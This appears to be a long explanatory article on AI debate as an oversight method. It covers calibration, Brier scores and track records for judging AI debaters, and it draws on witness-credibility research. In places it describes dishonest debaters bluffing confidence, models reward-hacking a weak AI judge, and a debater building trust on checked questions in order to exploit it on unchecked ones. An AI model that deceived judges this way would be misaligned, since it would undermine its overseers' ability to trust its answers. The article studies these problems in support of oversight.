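# Track records and spot-checks for judging how well calibrated an AI debater is

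## Stated confidence, calibration and what a debate judge can see

AI debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game for training models. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

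Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge can know far less than the debaters because the dispute narrows as it goes on. One debater attacks a single step of the other's argument, the other defends that step, and they continue until they reach a point small enough for the judge to check. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing the pixels, it picked the honest debater's answer on 88.9% of the images.

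Debates in ordinary language have given more uneven results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. Debate looks better as a training method in the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model trained without an opponent quickly learned to exploit the errors of its weaker AI judge, while under debate the judge's performance held up throughout training.

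### When the judge can check nothing

The narrowing can fail because a debater can sometimes easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a major obstacle to provably correct debate. The narrowing can also fail when a question depends on facts that neither debater can show the judge. Irving and colleagues gave a simple example: two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if the coin stays hidden.

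A judge in that position still sees how sure each side sounds. Relying on this can be reasonable, because confidence and accuracy often go together, though sometimes only weakly, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in their review of earlier work in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confident speakers as knowledgeable. But a debater chooses its own words, and it can state 99% as easily as 65%.

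Suppose a city is considering a new coating for its water pipes and wants to know whether it will crack within ten years. The honest debater answers yes with 65% probability, because laboratory tests point that way but ran for only eighteen months. The dishonest debater answers no with 99% probability and describes a chemical mechanism that the judge, a city official, cannot test. If 65% is the right figure on the evidence, a judge who sides with the more confident debater in disputes like this one will be wrong 65 times in 100. Worse, the honest debater loses, and training that rewards wins will push it to stop expressing doubt.

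Irving and colleagues foresaw part of this. They wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could know better. They also suggested that debaters state a confidence for each point when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Both ideas need a judge who can tell warranted doubt from unwarranted doubt, which the official cannot do in the pipe coating case. The usual incentives don't help either. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge's score depended on the probability the judge had placed on the correct answer, and each debater's score depended on the probability the judge had placed on that debater's own answer. This scoring rewarded the judge for being candid about uncertainty,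 but rewarded debaters only for getting the judge to agree with them.

Models express little doubt when left to themselves. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tracked models' estimates of their own chance of winning during a debate. When a model debated another instance of itself, the average estimate rose from 64% at the opening to 75% at the close, even though equal opponents cannot both win more than half the time. Confidence also influences other models. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where pairs of models debated questions of cause and effect, a model was more likely to give up its answer when its opponent was more confident.

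AI judges can resist a confident tone on subjects they know. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers to factual questions so that the wrong one sounded certain and the right one hesitant, and three AI judges still chose correctly in 92% to 99% of cases. When the wrong answers included invented citations instead, accuracy fell to between 51% and 79%. The judges could often rely on their own knowledge for these questions, which the city official cannot do. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that human judges of detective mysteries, all working from the same story evidence, shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used manipulative rhetoric.

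### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Within a single debate, the judge can't tell whether a debater that states 99% confidence in a claim knows it is true or is bluffing. A track record, which lists the debater's past claims with the stated confidence and outcome of each, gives the judge some evidence about which is more likely.

Calibration is the match between a debater's stated confidence and how often its claims prove true. When a well-calibrated debater states claims at 70% confidence, about 70% of them turn out to be true. A debater is overconfident if its claims prove true less often than its stated confidence implies. Resolution is how well a debater's confidence separates true claims from false ones. A debater that states every claim at 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because its confidence is the same for true and false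 claims.

Psychologists who study advice use "calibration" more loosely. Sah and colleagues quote a definition from earlier research on witnesses, "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong", and *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* defines it as how well an informant's confidence predicts the likelihood of being correct. In the first experiment by Sah and colleagues, an adviser who stated about 30% confidence and was wrong every time counted as well calibrated. A weather forecaster with that record would be miscalibrated by about 30 points. The psychologists' sense is closer to resolution, so an audience that punishes confident errors in their studies may still not respond to the difference between 75% and 90%.

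The standard way to score a record comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what forecasters now call the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original formula added up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so gave exactly twice these values.)

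The score has a property that matters a good deal when the speaker has reasons to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true belief and by stating nothing else. Suppose a debater's honest probability for a claim is q and it states p. Its expected Brier score is

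q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what the debater states. The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so stating anything other than the honest figure makes the expected score worse. Brier remarked that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If a debater's honest figure for the pipe coating cracking is 65%, it expects a score of 0.2275 for stating 65% and a worse score of about 0.343 for stating 99%.

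Some scoring rules that look sensible reward overstated confidence. If organisers scored a debater by the probability it had placed on the true outcome, a debater that was correctly 65% confident would average 0.545 by reporting 65% and 0.65 by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn against linear scores for that reason. Some forecasting platforms use proper rules. Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier rule and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

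### Twenty checked claims

Suppose the organisers of a debate check 20 claims by each of two debaters. Debater A always says 90% and is right 15 times. Debater B always says 70% and is right 14 times. A's squared error is 0.01 for each correct claim and 0.81 for each wrong one. B's is 0.09 for each correct claim and 0.49 for each wrong one. Both total 4.2, or 0.21 per claim. They tie because A's overconfidence offsets its slightly higher accuracy, while B's confidence matches its accuracy exactly.

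A judge who has seen the record can correct for A's overconfidence. Claims that A states at 90% come true 75% of the time, so the judge reads A's 90% as 75%. The score on those readings falls to 0.1875, which is better than B's. A known record therefore makes even an overconfident debater useful. Brier found similar overconfidence in a series of 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. In a debate, the judge can make that adjustment without the debater's help.

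Debaters can also differ in resolution. Suppose debater C is also right 15 times out of 20, but says 90% on ten claims, of which nine hold, and 60% on the other ten, of which six hold. C's score is 0.165. No relabelling of A's constant 90% can match that, because A gives the five claims that will fail the same confidence as the fifteen that will hold.

| Debater | Stated confidence | Right out of 20 | Brier score as stated | Brier score once the judge re-reads |
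| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% every time | 15 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |
| B | 70% every time | 14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on ten claims, 60% on ten | 15 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

People can learn to reinterpret an AI's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 participants to judge whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone, and told them the outcome after each of 50 trials. Among participants shown an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. The conditions were favourable, since the AI's confidence had very high resolution (an ideal observer could have reached 97%) and participants only had to learn the confidence level above which to judge an answer right.

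Li and Steyvers describe the re-reading with a straight line in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a probability implies:

log odds believed = b + w × log odds stated

In the formula, b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to changes in the stated confidence. From debater A's record, the judge can learn how to adjust a 90% claim but very little about how to adjust claims at other confidence levels. To adjust 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1), the judge can divide the odds by three, which lowers b, or take their square root, which halves w. Both methods fit A's record perfectly. If A later claims 60%, dividing by three gives 33% and taking the square root gives 55%.

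The example also assumes that A will keep being right 75% of the time, and twenty claims are too few to reliably tell 75% from 70%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores can be compared directly only when they cover the same set of questions. Otherwise, A may look better than B because A's questions were easier.

### Checking a claim and scoring a debater

A judge can check an AI debater by verifying a claim inside the debate or by scoring the debater on other questions. The experiments of Michael and colleagues relied on verification. Their debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, and could quote brief passages from it, which were highlighted to show the judge that they were genuine. Judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong. The debaters' reputations can't have contributed much, because judges did not learn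 who the debaters were until the session was over and they had filled out a feedback form. A genuine quotation is evidence about the question itself, whoever produces it. But verification needs something the judge can inspect, and the decisive evidence about the pipe coating won't be available for ten years.

Organisers can score a debater without knowing the disputed fact. They can mix in check questions, whose answers they know or can find out, and show the judge how often each debater was right at each level of stated confidence. This record is evidence about the debater, so to apply it to the pipe coating, the judge has to infer that a debater who says 99% about the coating is as reliable as it was when it said 99% on the check questions. Spot-checks, in which someone verifies a few randomly chosen claims out of many, can provide evidence about both the claims and the debater, since a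 claim verified in one debate also goes into the debater's record for the next. All of these methods depend on feedback, meaning that someone tells the judge the right answer afterwards. Michael and colleagues gave their judges feedback after every debate but cautioned that this may not be possible in a deployed system.

Researchers disagree about whether judges would use such records well. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, hold that people trust confidence only until they get evidence of how well it tracks the truth, a hypothesis known as the presumption of calibration. Others hold that confidence continues to sway people, who favour the more confident adviser even when shown a mixed record, or never look the record up. The result may depend largely on feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants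 Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust a reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%, while people without feedback followed the unreliable one at least as often as the reliable one. Another concern is that, if judges do learn from records, a debater could earn their trust on the check questions and then exploit it on a question that nobody can check.

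## The view that audiences punish overconfidence once outcomes are known

Much of the case for showing judges a debater's record comes from experiments on courtroom witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confident witnesses are more persuasive at first but lose more credibility after a mistake than witnesses who had admitted doubt. If judges of AI debates behave the same way, a debater that bluffs by claiming 99% confidence has an advantage only while the judge knows nothing about its past claims.

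### Trusting confidence until there is a record

MacCoun and colleagues explain the pattern through the presumption of calibration. Listeners first assume that a speaker is confident only with good reason, so they believe the more confident of two speakers. Once they have evidence of how well a speaker's confidence has matched the facts, they rely on that instead.

Without a track record, a judge who relies on the confidence heuristic and a judge who presumes that confident debaters are well calibrated both favour the more confident debater. Once outcomes are known, the first judge may go on favouring that debater, because the heuristic ignores accuracy, while the second should abandon that debater if its record is bad. Sah and colleagues note that the presumption of calibration may also be quick and intuitive, so we can't tell which kind of judge people are by watching them choose without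 feedback.

A single mistake can change a judge's mind about a debater. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 90% chance that a debater is well calibrated and a 10% chance that it is a bluffer, which is right only 60% of the time whatever confidence it states. One of the debater's 99% claims then proves false. A calibrated debater gets 1 in 100 such claims wrong and a bluffer gets 40, so the odds that this debater is calibrated drop from 9 to 1 to 9 × (0.01 / 0.40), or 0.225 to 1, and the judge's belief falls from 90% to 18%. If the debater had claimed only 65%, the same mistake would have left that belief at 89%, because a calibrated debater gets 35 in 100 such claims wrong. A careful reasoner would therefore punish a confident error far more than a hesitant one, and the witness experiments tested whether ordinary readers do.

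### One mistake comes to light

In the first experiment by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript from a burglary trial. The key prosecution witness was either certain of his testimony or said he was not. In half of the versions he also made a mistake, saying that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that readers found the certain witness more credible than the uncertain one if neither made a mistake, but less credible if both did. The difference carried over to verdicts, with readers as likely to find the defendant guilty when the witness made the mistake but had admitted doubt as when he was certain and made no mistake.

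In the second experiment, which was closer to a debate, 103 participants read two witnesses' conflicting accounts of a car accident. *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) describes one witness as highly confident about everything, including the weather and what he had been doing earlier that day. The other was just as confident about the accident and the weather but less sure about his earlier activities. Participants at first found the fully confident witness more credible. The researchers then told them that both witnesses were right about the weather and wrong about what they had been doing.

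The two witnesses now had identical records and differed only in how sure they had been of the detail they got wrong. The confident witness lost his lead in both accounts of the result, though Jarrett reports that participants switched to finding the less confident witness more credible, while Lebensfeld describes the two as ending up about equal. Participants learned the truth about two side details, but not about who had caused the accident, and had to decide how far to trust each witness on the rest, as a debate judge with check questions would have to do.

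Participants in these studies might simply have turned against confidence, since the witness who suffered less from the mistake had also sounded less confident overall. In their first experiment, MacCoun and colleagues added conditions in which the less confident witness was the badly calibrated one, sure of the detail he got wrong and unsure of the detail he got right. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom participants found credible, and that credibility depended on the match between them.

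A confident mistake can also reduce trust in a later decision by the same witness. Lebensfeld describes research by Smalarz and colleagues (2020) on witnesses who viewed more than one police lineup. If a witness had first picked someone known to be innocent, people trusted the witness's next identification less when the witness had been confident in the first.

### Children and distracted adults

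*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011) reports four experiments comparing adults with children aged 5 and 6. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes the story that participants heard, in which someone hit a ball through a window. One witness was certain that Tyler did it, and the other was certain that Kenny did. Both were certain that the day had been sunny. One also said she knew the ball was red, while the other thought maybe it was blue.

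Adults and children both first sided with the witness who was sure of everything. The experimenters then revealed that it had been sunny but that the ball was white. Adults switched to the witness who had been unsure about the ball, while children stayed with the one who had been sure. A further experiment, in which the speakers taught new words, gave the same result for children. The children used accuracy and confidence as separate clues, but not how well the two matched.

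In the fourth experiment, adults did a second task while they weighed the testimony, and they now chose as the children had, favouring the witness who had been more confident overall. The story helps explain this, because each witness was right once and wrong once, so counting correct answers produces a tie. To favour the better-calibrated witness, a listener has to remember how sure each one was of each claim and compare that with what turned out to be true, which is harder to do while distracted than remembering who sounded more certain.

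Later studies suggest that children struggle more with keeping track of how accurate each speaker has been than with the idea that confidence can be unjustified. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) showed 4- and 5-year-olds a confident speaker who made absurd mistakes, such as saying that whales live in the ground, and a hesitant speaker who was right. When the two then disagreed about unfamiliar animals, the older half of the children followed the confident speaker 32% of the time, and the younger half 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Birch and colleagues removed the need to track accuracy by letting children see which speakers had looked inside a box. By about the age of 4, children preferred a confident speaker who had looked to an equally confident one who had not.

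Birch and colleagues also found in pilot tests that some children defended the confident speaker by inventing a reason she would know the answer, such as that she had peeked earlier. The researchers prevented this by telling children that her answers were wrong. Adults might make similar excuses for an AI system, since it is harder to judge what an AI system knows than what a person standing next to a closed box knows.

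The result for distracted adults matters more for debate than the result for children. A judge following a technical dispute between two AI systems already has a demanding task. If the judge also has to remember which claims each debater made at 90% confidence and which of those failed, calibration may be the first thing the judge stops considering. Organisers could reduce the burden by comparing each debater's stated confidence with the outcomes and showing the judge the result.

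### Confidence as a pledge

Listeners who presume that speakers are calibrated treat an error as evidence about the speaker. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that confidence also commits the speaker to the message. They reason that listeners have grounds to ignore speakers, who can abuse communication. A speaker can overcome this by committing to a message, which means accepting a loss, often of reputation, if the message proves unreliable. Listeners then have a reason to believe confident speakers, because a speaker with weak evidence would be taking a large risk.

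The logic can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a debater gains G in persuasion by claiming 99% instead of something more modest, and loses L in reputation if someone shows the claim to be false. Let q be the probability that the claim is true and s the probability that someone checks it. Claiming 99% then pays when

G > s × (1 − q) × L

A debater with a 95% chance of being right expects to lose 0.05 × s × L. The dishonest debater in the pipe coating dispute has a 35% chance of being right and expects to lose 0.65 × s × L, which is 13 times as much. A penalty of the right size would deter the dishonest debater while leaving the well-informed one free to speak confidently. But if nobody will check the claim, s is zero and neither debater expects to lose anything by making the pledge.

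Vullioud and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments. In three of them, two people gave the same advice, one confidently and the other not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the unconfident one more after learning that the advice had been bad. Two of the experiments also included advisers whom participants had followed because they seemed competent. When the advice proved bad, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one, as expected if listeners punish a broken pledge. Listeners who only weigh evidence could also respond this way, since one mistake may be weaker evidence against someone they have other reasons to think competent.

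Speakers can limit how far they commit to a claim by how they word it. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, describe a trade-off in which commitment makes a message more acceptable but harms the speaker more if the message proves unreliable. Someone who only hints at a claim can later deny having meant it. Confidence conveyed by tone and posture is similarly deniable, and Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that exposed overconfidence hurt people who had expressed it in words but usually not those who had expressed it through their manner. Requiring an AI debater to attach a probability to each claim removes most of this deniability. However, concern for their reputation restrains people because they want others to trust them later, whereas a bad record restrains an AI debater only if it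 affects what the debater's training rewards.

### Reasonable mistakes and lucky guesses

In the second experiment by MacCoun and colleagues, two witnesses to a car accident misidentified a passenger, and the confident one lost credibility when participants learned of the mistake. Participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin, which gave the witnesses a good reason for the error, and the confident witness's credibility returned to its original level.

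Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated this experiment online with 108 people and ran a reversed version with another 109. In both versions, the two witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault but named the same passenger, one confidently and the other not. In the reversed version, bothSwitnesses named the right passenger, but security camera footage later showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face. Participants rated each witness's credibility three times on a scale from 1 to 6 and chose which witness to believe.

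| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Share believing the confident witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both named the wrong passenger | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Testimony only (reversed version) | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both named the right passenger | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen the face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

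A good excuse restored most of the confident witness's credibility, although his final rating of 4.07 was still slightly below his initial rating. When he was right only because of a lucky guess, he ended up less credible than before anyone knew he was right. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that people care more about whether confidence fits the speaker's evidence than whether it fits the outcome.

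That is sensible but hard to apply in a debate. The researchers supplied the information about the twin, and participants had no reason to doubt it. In a debate, the excuse would come from the debater that made the mistake, and a judge who can't test its argument about pipe coatings probably can't test its excuse either. Lucky guesses are also a problem, because a check question shows only whether the debater was right. A longer record helps with both problems, because luck tends to even out over many claims and a calibrated debater needs no excuse for getting one in ten of its 90% claims wrong.

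Participants also failed to mark down the unsure witness for hesitating, although he had been right about the passenger and could have been more confident. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a debater that reports 65% when its actual estimate is 95% worsens its expected score by 0.09. If audiences penalize overconfidence but not underconfidence, debaters have a reason to hedge. The confident witness did gain when he turned out to be right, which offsets some of that incentive.

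People sometimes reject unwarranted confidence without seeing any outcomes. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite Kominsky and colleagues (2016), who found that people tend to believe a confident speaker when the answer is knowable and a cautious one when it is not. A city official who realises that eighteen months of tests cannot show how a coating will perform in ten years might side with the honest debater from the start.

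But people can misjudge what is knowable. Lebensfeld describes experiments, conducted with Smalarz, in which people learned that a witness had seen a crime under poor conditions, such as bad lighting. This reduced belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, until people believed both at similar rates. Some researchers argue that highly confident identifications are very likely to be accurate even under those conditions, if the police ran the lineup properly. Jury instructions making this point did not remove the effect, and expert testimony only weakened it. Lebensfeld then tested whether people doubted the confident witnesses because they thought them poorly calibrated. The results did not support that explanation, possibly because the information given about calibration failed to change people's impressions. An AI debater that knows something surprising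 could meet the same disbelief.

### From witness statements to debate records

Most of this evidence comes from written stories about invented people. That matters less for AI debate than for most other uses of the research, since a debate judge also reads text by speakers they have never met. The courtroom setting is a reasonable match too, because a debate judge is also asked for a verdict. Pozzi and Mazzarella do caution that accuracy and evidence are especially prominent in court, and that mistakes might harm speakers more or less in other settings.

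A more serious limit is that the vignettes rely on one conspicuous mistake. A witness who is certain and wrong has overstated his confidence, but a debater that says 95% and is wrong may be perfectly calibrated. Over 20 independent claims at 95%, such a debater has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰). If judges react to it as participants reacted to the confident witness, they will often punish a well-calibrated debater. The vignettes can't show whether judges would look at the whole record instead, because the witnesses had hardly any record.

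The experimenters also gave participants indisputable outcomes for free. Sah and colleagues found that when feedback was unavailable or costly, confident advisers kept their influence regardless of accuracy. Organisers can supply the outcomes of any check questions they use, so this limit matters mainly when they leave judges to look up the record themselves.

Most results from the witness studies are credibility ratings. Sah and colleagues point out that someone may report disliking a confident adviser and still be swayed by the advice. The guilty verdicts in the burglary study and the choices between witnesses come closer to measuring reliance, but participants in the witness studies faced no consequences for their answers.

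In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) measured reliance directly and paid people for accuracy. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and stated confidence, and could then revise their own answer. They worked with seven advisers who differed in accuracy, average confidence and resolution. In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each of 54 trials with each adviser. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice and compared this with the best possible use of the information participants had.

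Participants adjusted to the different advisers, which generally made them more accurate, as the presumption of calibration predicts. But they fell well short of the best possible accuracy. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser in general to each particular answer. The same errors persisted in a second experiment, even though the researchers described each adviser's characteristics explicitly. Working out a debater's record for the judge may therefore not be enough, because the judge still has to apply it when the debater says it is 99% sure about the pipes.

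## The view that confidence pays even after it is exposed

The witness experiments suggest that a confident mistake hurts a speaker's credibility more than a hesitant one. But other psychologists have found that people still prefer overconfident advisers, and defer to overconfident colleagues, after seeing how they performed. If debate judges behave that way, a track record will do little to hurt a debater that claims 99% confidence about the pipe coating and is often wrong, or to help one that admits doubt and has a good record.

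### Two advisers and 24 stocks

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified. The students could see the advisers' past accuracy, yet in all three experiments they tended to prefer the extreme adviser. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

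The students also misread the record. They thought the extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many correct calls they believed he had made. A call counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 60% and 95% were equally correct when the stock rose. Price and Stone attributed the misreading to the confidence heuristic.

People might prefer an adviser with a bad Brier score. Suppose both advisers call 16 of the 24 stocks correctly, but one always states 67% confidence in his call and the other always states 95%. The first scores 0.22 and the second 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% for every stock.

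Still, an investor who only wants to know whether to buy gets equally good advice from both advisers, and so loses nothing by preferring the extreme one. But debaters contradict each other, so a judge has to decide how much weight each one's confidence deserves, and overstated confidence can lead the judge to the wrong answer.

People can rely on confidence even when they know it carries no information. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe an experiment in which researchers told some people they had done well on a maths test and others that they had done badly, to make them confident or unconfident about the next one. The two groups performed about equally on that next test. Other participants, who knew that the researchers had assigned the confidence at random, bet money on which group would do better. They tended to bet on the confident group and lost money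 as a result.

It is unclear whether more thoughtful judges would resist the appeal of confidence. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition") seemed to favour the extreme adviser more than other students did. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, but this effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. The results may differ because enjoying thought is a different trait from questioning a first impression. Organisers who pick judges for their interest in hard problems can't assume that those judges will discount unjustified confidence.

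### How competition raises stated confidence

If confidence attracts customers, advisers have a reason to exaggerate theirs, and more reason when they have rivals. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice, either in competition with other sellers or each paired with a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both settings, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident.

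Competing advisers can push each other to overstate their confidence. Suppose two advisers each have evidence that justifies 65% confidence, and customers buy from whoever sounds surer. If both say 65%, they split the market. If one then says 70%, that adviser takes every customer, and the other has to say 75% to win them back. They keep raising their stated confidence until both say 99% or 100%. They then split the market again, so neither has gained anything, but customers can no longer tell from the stated confidence who has good evidence. An adviser without a rival may still exaggerate to make a sale, but doesn't have to keep exceeding a competitor's claims.

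Moore and Bazerman call this a "confidence arms race" when it happens among politicians. They cite Radzevick and Moore's experiments and later work by Van Zant (2022) on self-promotion as a motive for advisers' confidence. They point out that if every candidate expresses maximal confidence, voters learn nothing from it.

Two AI debaters compete in the same way. They don't need to plan the escalation, because each debater's gains put pressure on the other, and training that rewards wins can drive both. This extends Radzevick and Moore's market experiments, which did not test AI debate, but the escalation needs only a reward for winning and a judge who responds to confidence.

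A penalty for miscalibration could slow the race, as a simple model shows. Suppose a debater that states confidence c against a rival's r wins with probability ½ + (c − r), so that a lead of ten percentage points adds ten points to its chance of winning. Suppose training also subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between c and the debater's honest probability q, in the same way as the expected Brier score does. The debater then maximises

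½ + (c − r) − λ(c − q)²

where λ is the weight that training gives to calibration. The best choice is c = q + 1/(2λ), or 100% if that figure is higher. In the pipe coating dispute, the evidence gives 65% to the debater arguing that the coating will crack and 35% to the one arguing that it won't.

| Weight on calibration (λ) | "It will crack" (evidence supports 65%) | "It won't crack" (evidence supports 35%) |
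| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | states 100% | states 100% |
| 1 | states 100% | states 85% |
| 5 | states 75% | states 45% |
| 20 | states 67.5% | states 37.5% |

With no penalty for exaggerating, the judge can't tell the two debaters apart. With a moderate penalty, both still exaggerate, but by the same ten points, so the debater with better evidence sounds surer and a judge who knows the pattern can subtract the excess. A penalty can therefore help without making debaters fully candid, as long as it keeps their stated confidence below the maximum. But in the model, debaters state their confidence as a number that someone can score, which people in groups rarely do.

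### Keeping status after the results are in

Overconfident people often gain influence through their manner. Tenney and colleagues draw on research by Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), who found that such people speak first, dominate the conversation, talk with authority and defer little to others. People rarely state their confidence explicitly in group work, so others mostly infer it from this behaviour. They often treat people who overrate their own competence as though they were competent.

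Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) then tested what happens when a group learns that some members were overconfident. In three studies, they either measured overconfidence as it arose in groups or manipulated it through tone of voice and posture. Group members at first gave overconfident people higher status. After receiving clear, objective information about everyone's performance, they still did not rank the overconfident below people who had judged themselves accurately.

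This is hard to reconcile with the witness experiments, or with a study of job applicants by Tenney and Spellman (2011). Evaluators in that study first preferred applicants who had exaggerated a crucial skill, then passed them over after learning of the exaggeration, even though these applicants were as skilled as the others. Tenney and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of the dispute, suspected that the results differed because of how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses and applicants had put it into words, while the group members had mostly conveyed it through their manner.

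### Words compared with manner

In the first experiment, 444 people took a practice test in guessing emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose a partner for a second round, knowing that the average of their own score and the partner's would determine their chances in a $50 draw.

Half of the participants read statements by two candidates about a practice test. One said he had done excellently and better than the vast majority, and the other said he had probably scored below average. The rest watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the candidates gave only background information, such as where they were from. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs, looked up and spoke firmly, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants rated both men and picked one. They then learned that both had scored below average on the test,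 and rated and picked again.

The researchers repeated the experiment online with a different task, guessing people's ages, and then with women as candidates. They also ran it in a laboratory, where participants in the manner condition met the candidates in person and afterwards learned that both had scored about average.

| Version | Confidence in words: chose the confident candidate before → after the scores | Confidence in manner: before → after the scores |
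| --- | --- | --- |
| Male candidates, guessing emotions | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Male candidates, guessing ages | 59% → 36% | 69% → 66% |
| Female candidates | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
| Male candidates, in the laboratory | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |

After the scores came out, confident words no longer attracted a majority of participants, but a confident manner kept nearly all of its advantage. This pattern held across four samples. Participants had a small financial stake in their choice, unlike the readers of the witness stories.

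The confident man did lose appeal after he was exposed. On a scale from 1 to 6, his desirability as a partner in the first experiment fell from 4.39 to 2.80 when he had expressed confidence in words, and from 4.12 to 2.82 when he had only looked confident. The cautious man's ratings depended more on how he had expressed himself. They stayed at 3.19 when he had said that he probably did badly, but fell from 3.07 to 2.45 when he had only looked unsure. The other two online versions followed the same pattern. In the laboratory, the difference between words and manner came more from the confident man's extra loss when he had put his confidence into words.

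Stating confidence in words can therefore protect a cautious speaker as well as expose a bluffer. If a candidate predicts a low score and gets one, people can give him credit for being right, which they can't do if he only seemed nervous, because he made no prediction. Similarly, a debater that states 65% confidence can earn trust from its record, while one that only writes hesitantly may look weak.

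The two candidates had scored equally, so participants who stuck with the confident one gave up nothing they knew of. We can't tell from the experiments whether they would have kept a confident partner who had scored worse than the cautious one.

### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues explain the results by plausible deniability, which means that a speaker can deny having claimed something and nobody can prove otherwise. A test score can refute the claim "I did better than most people," but someone who talks loudly and sits back in a chair might be 60% or 95% sure, and might not be thinking about the test at all.

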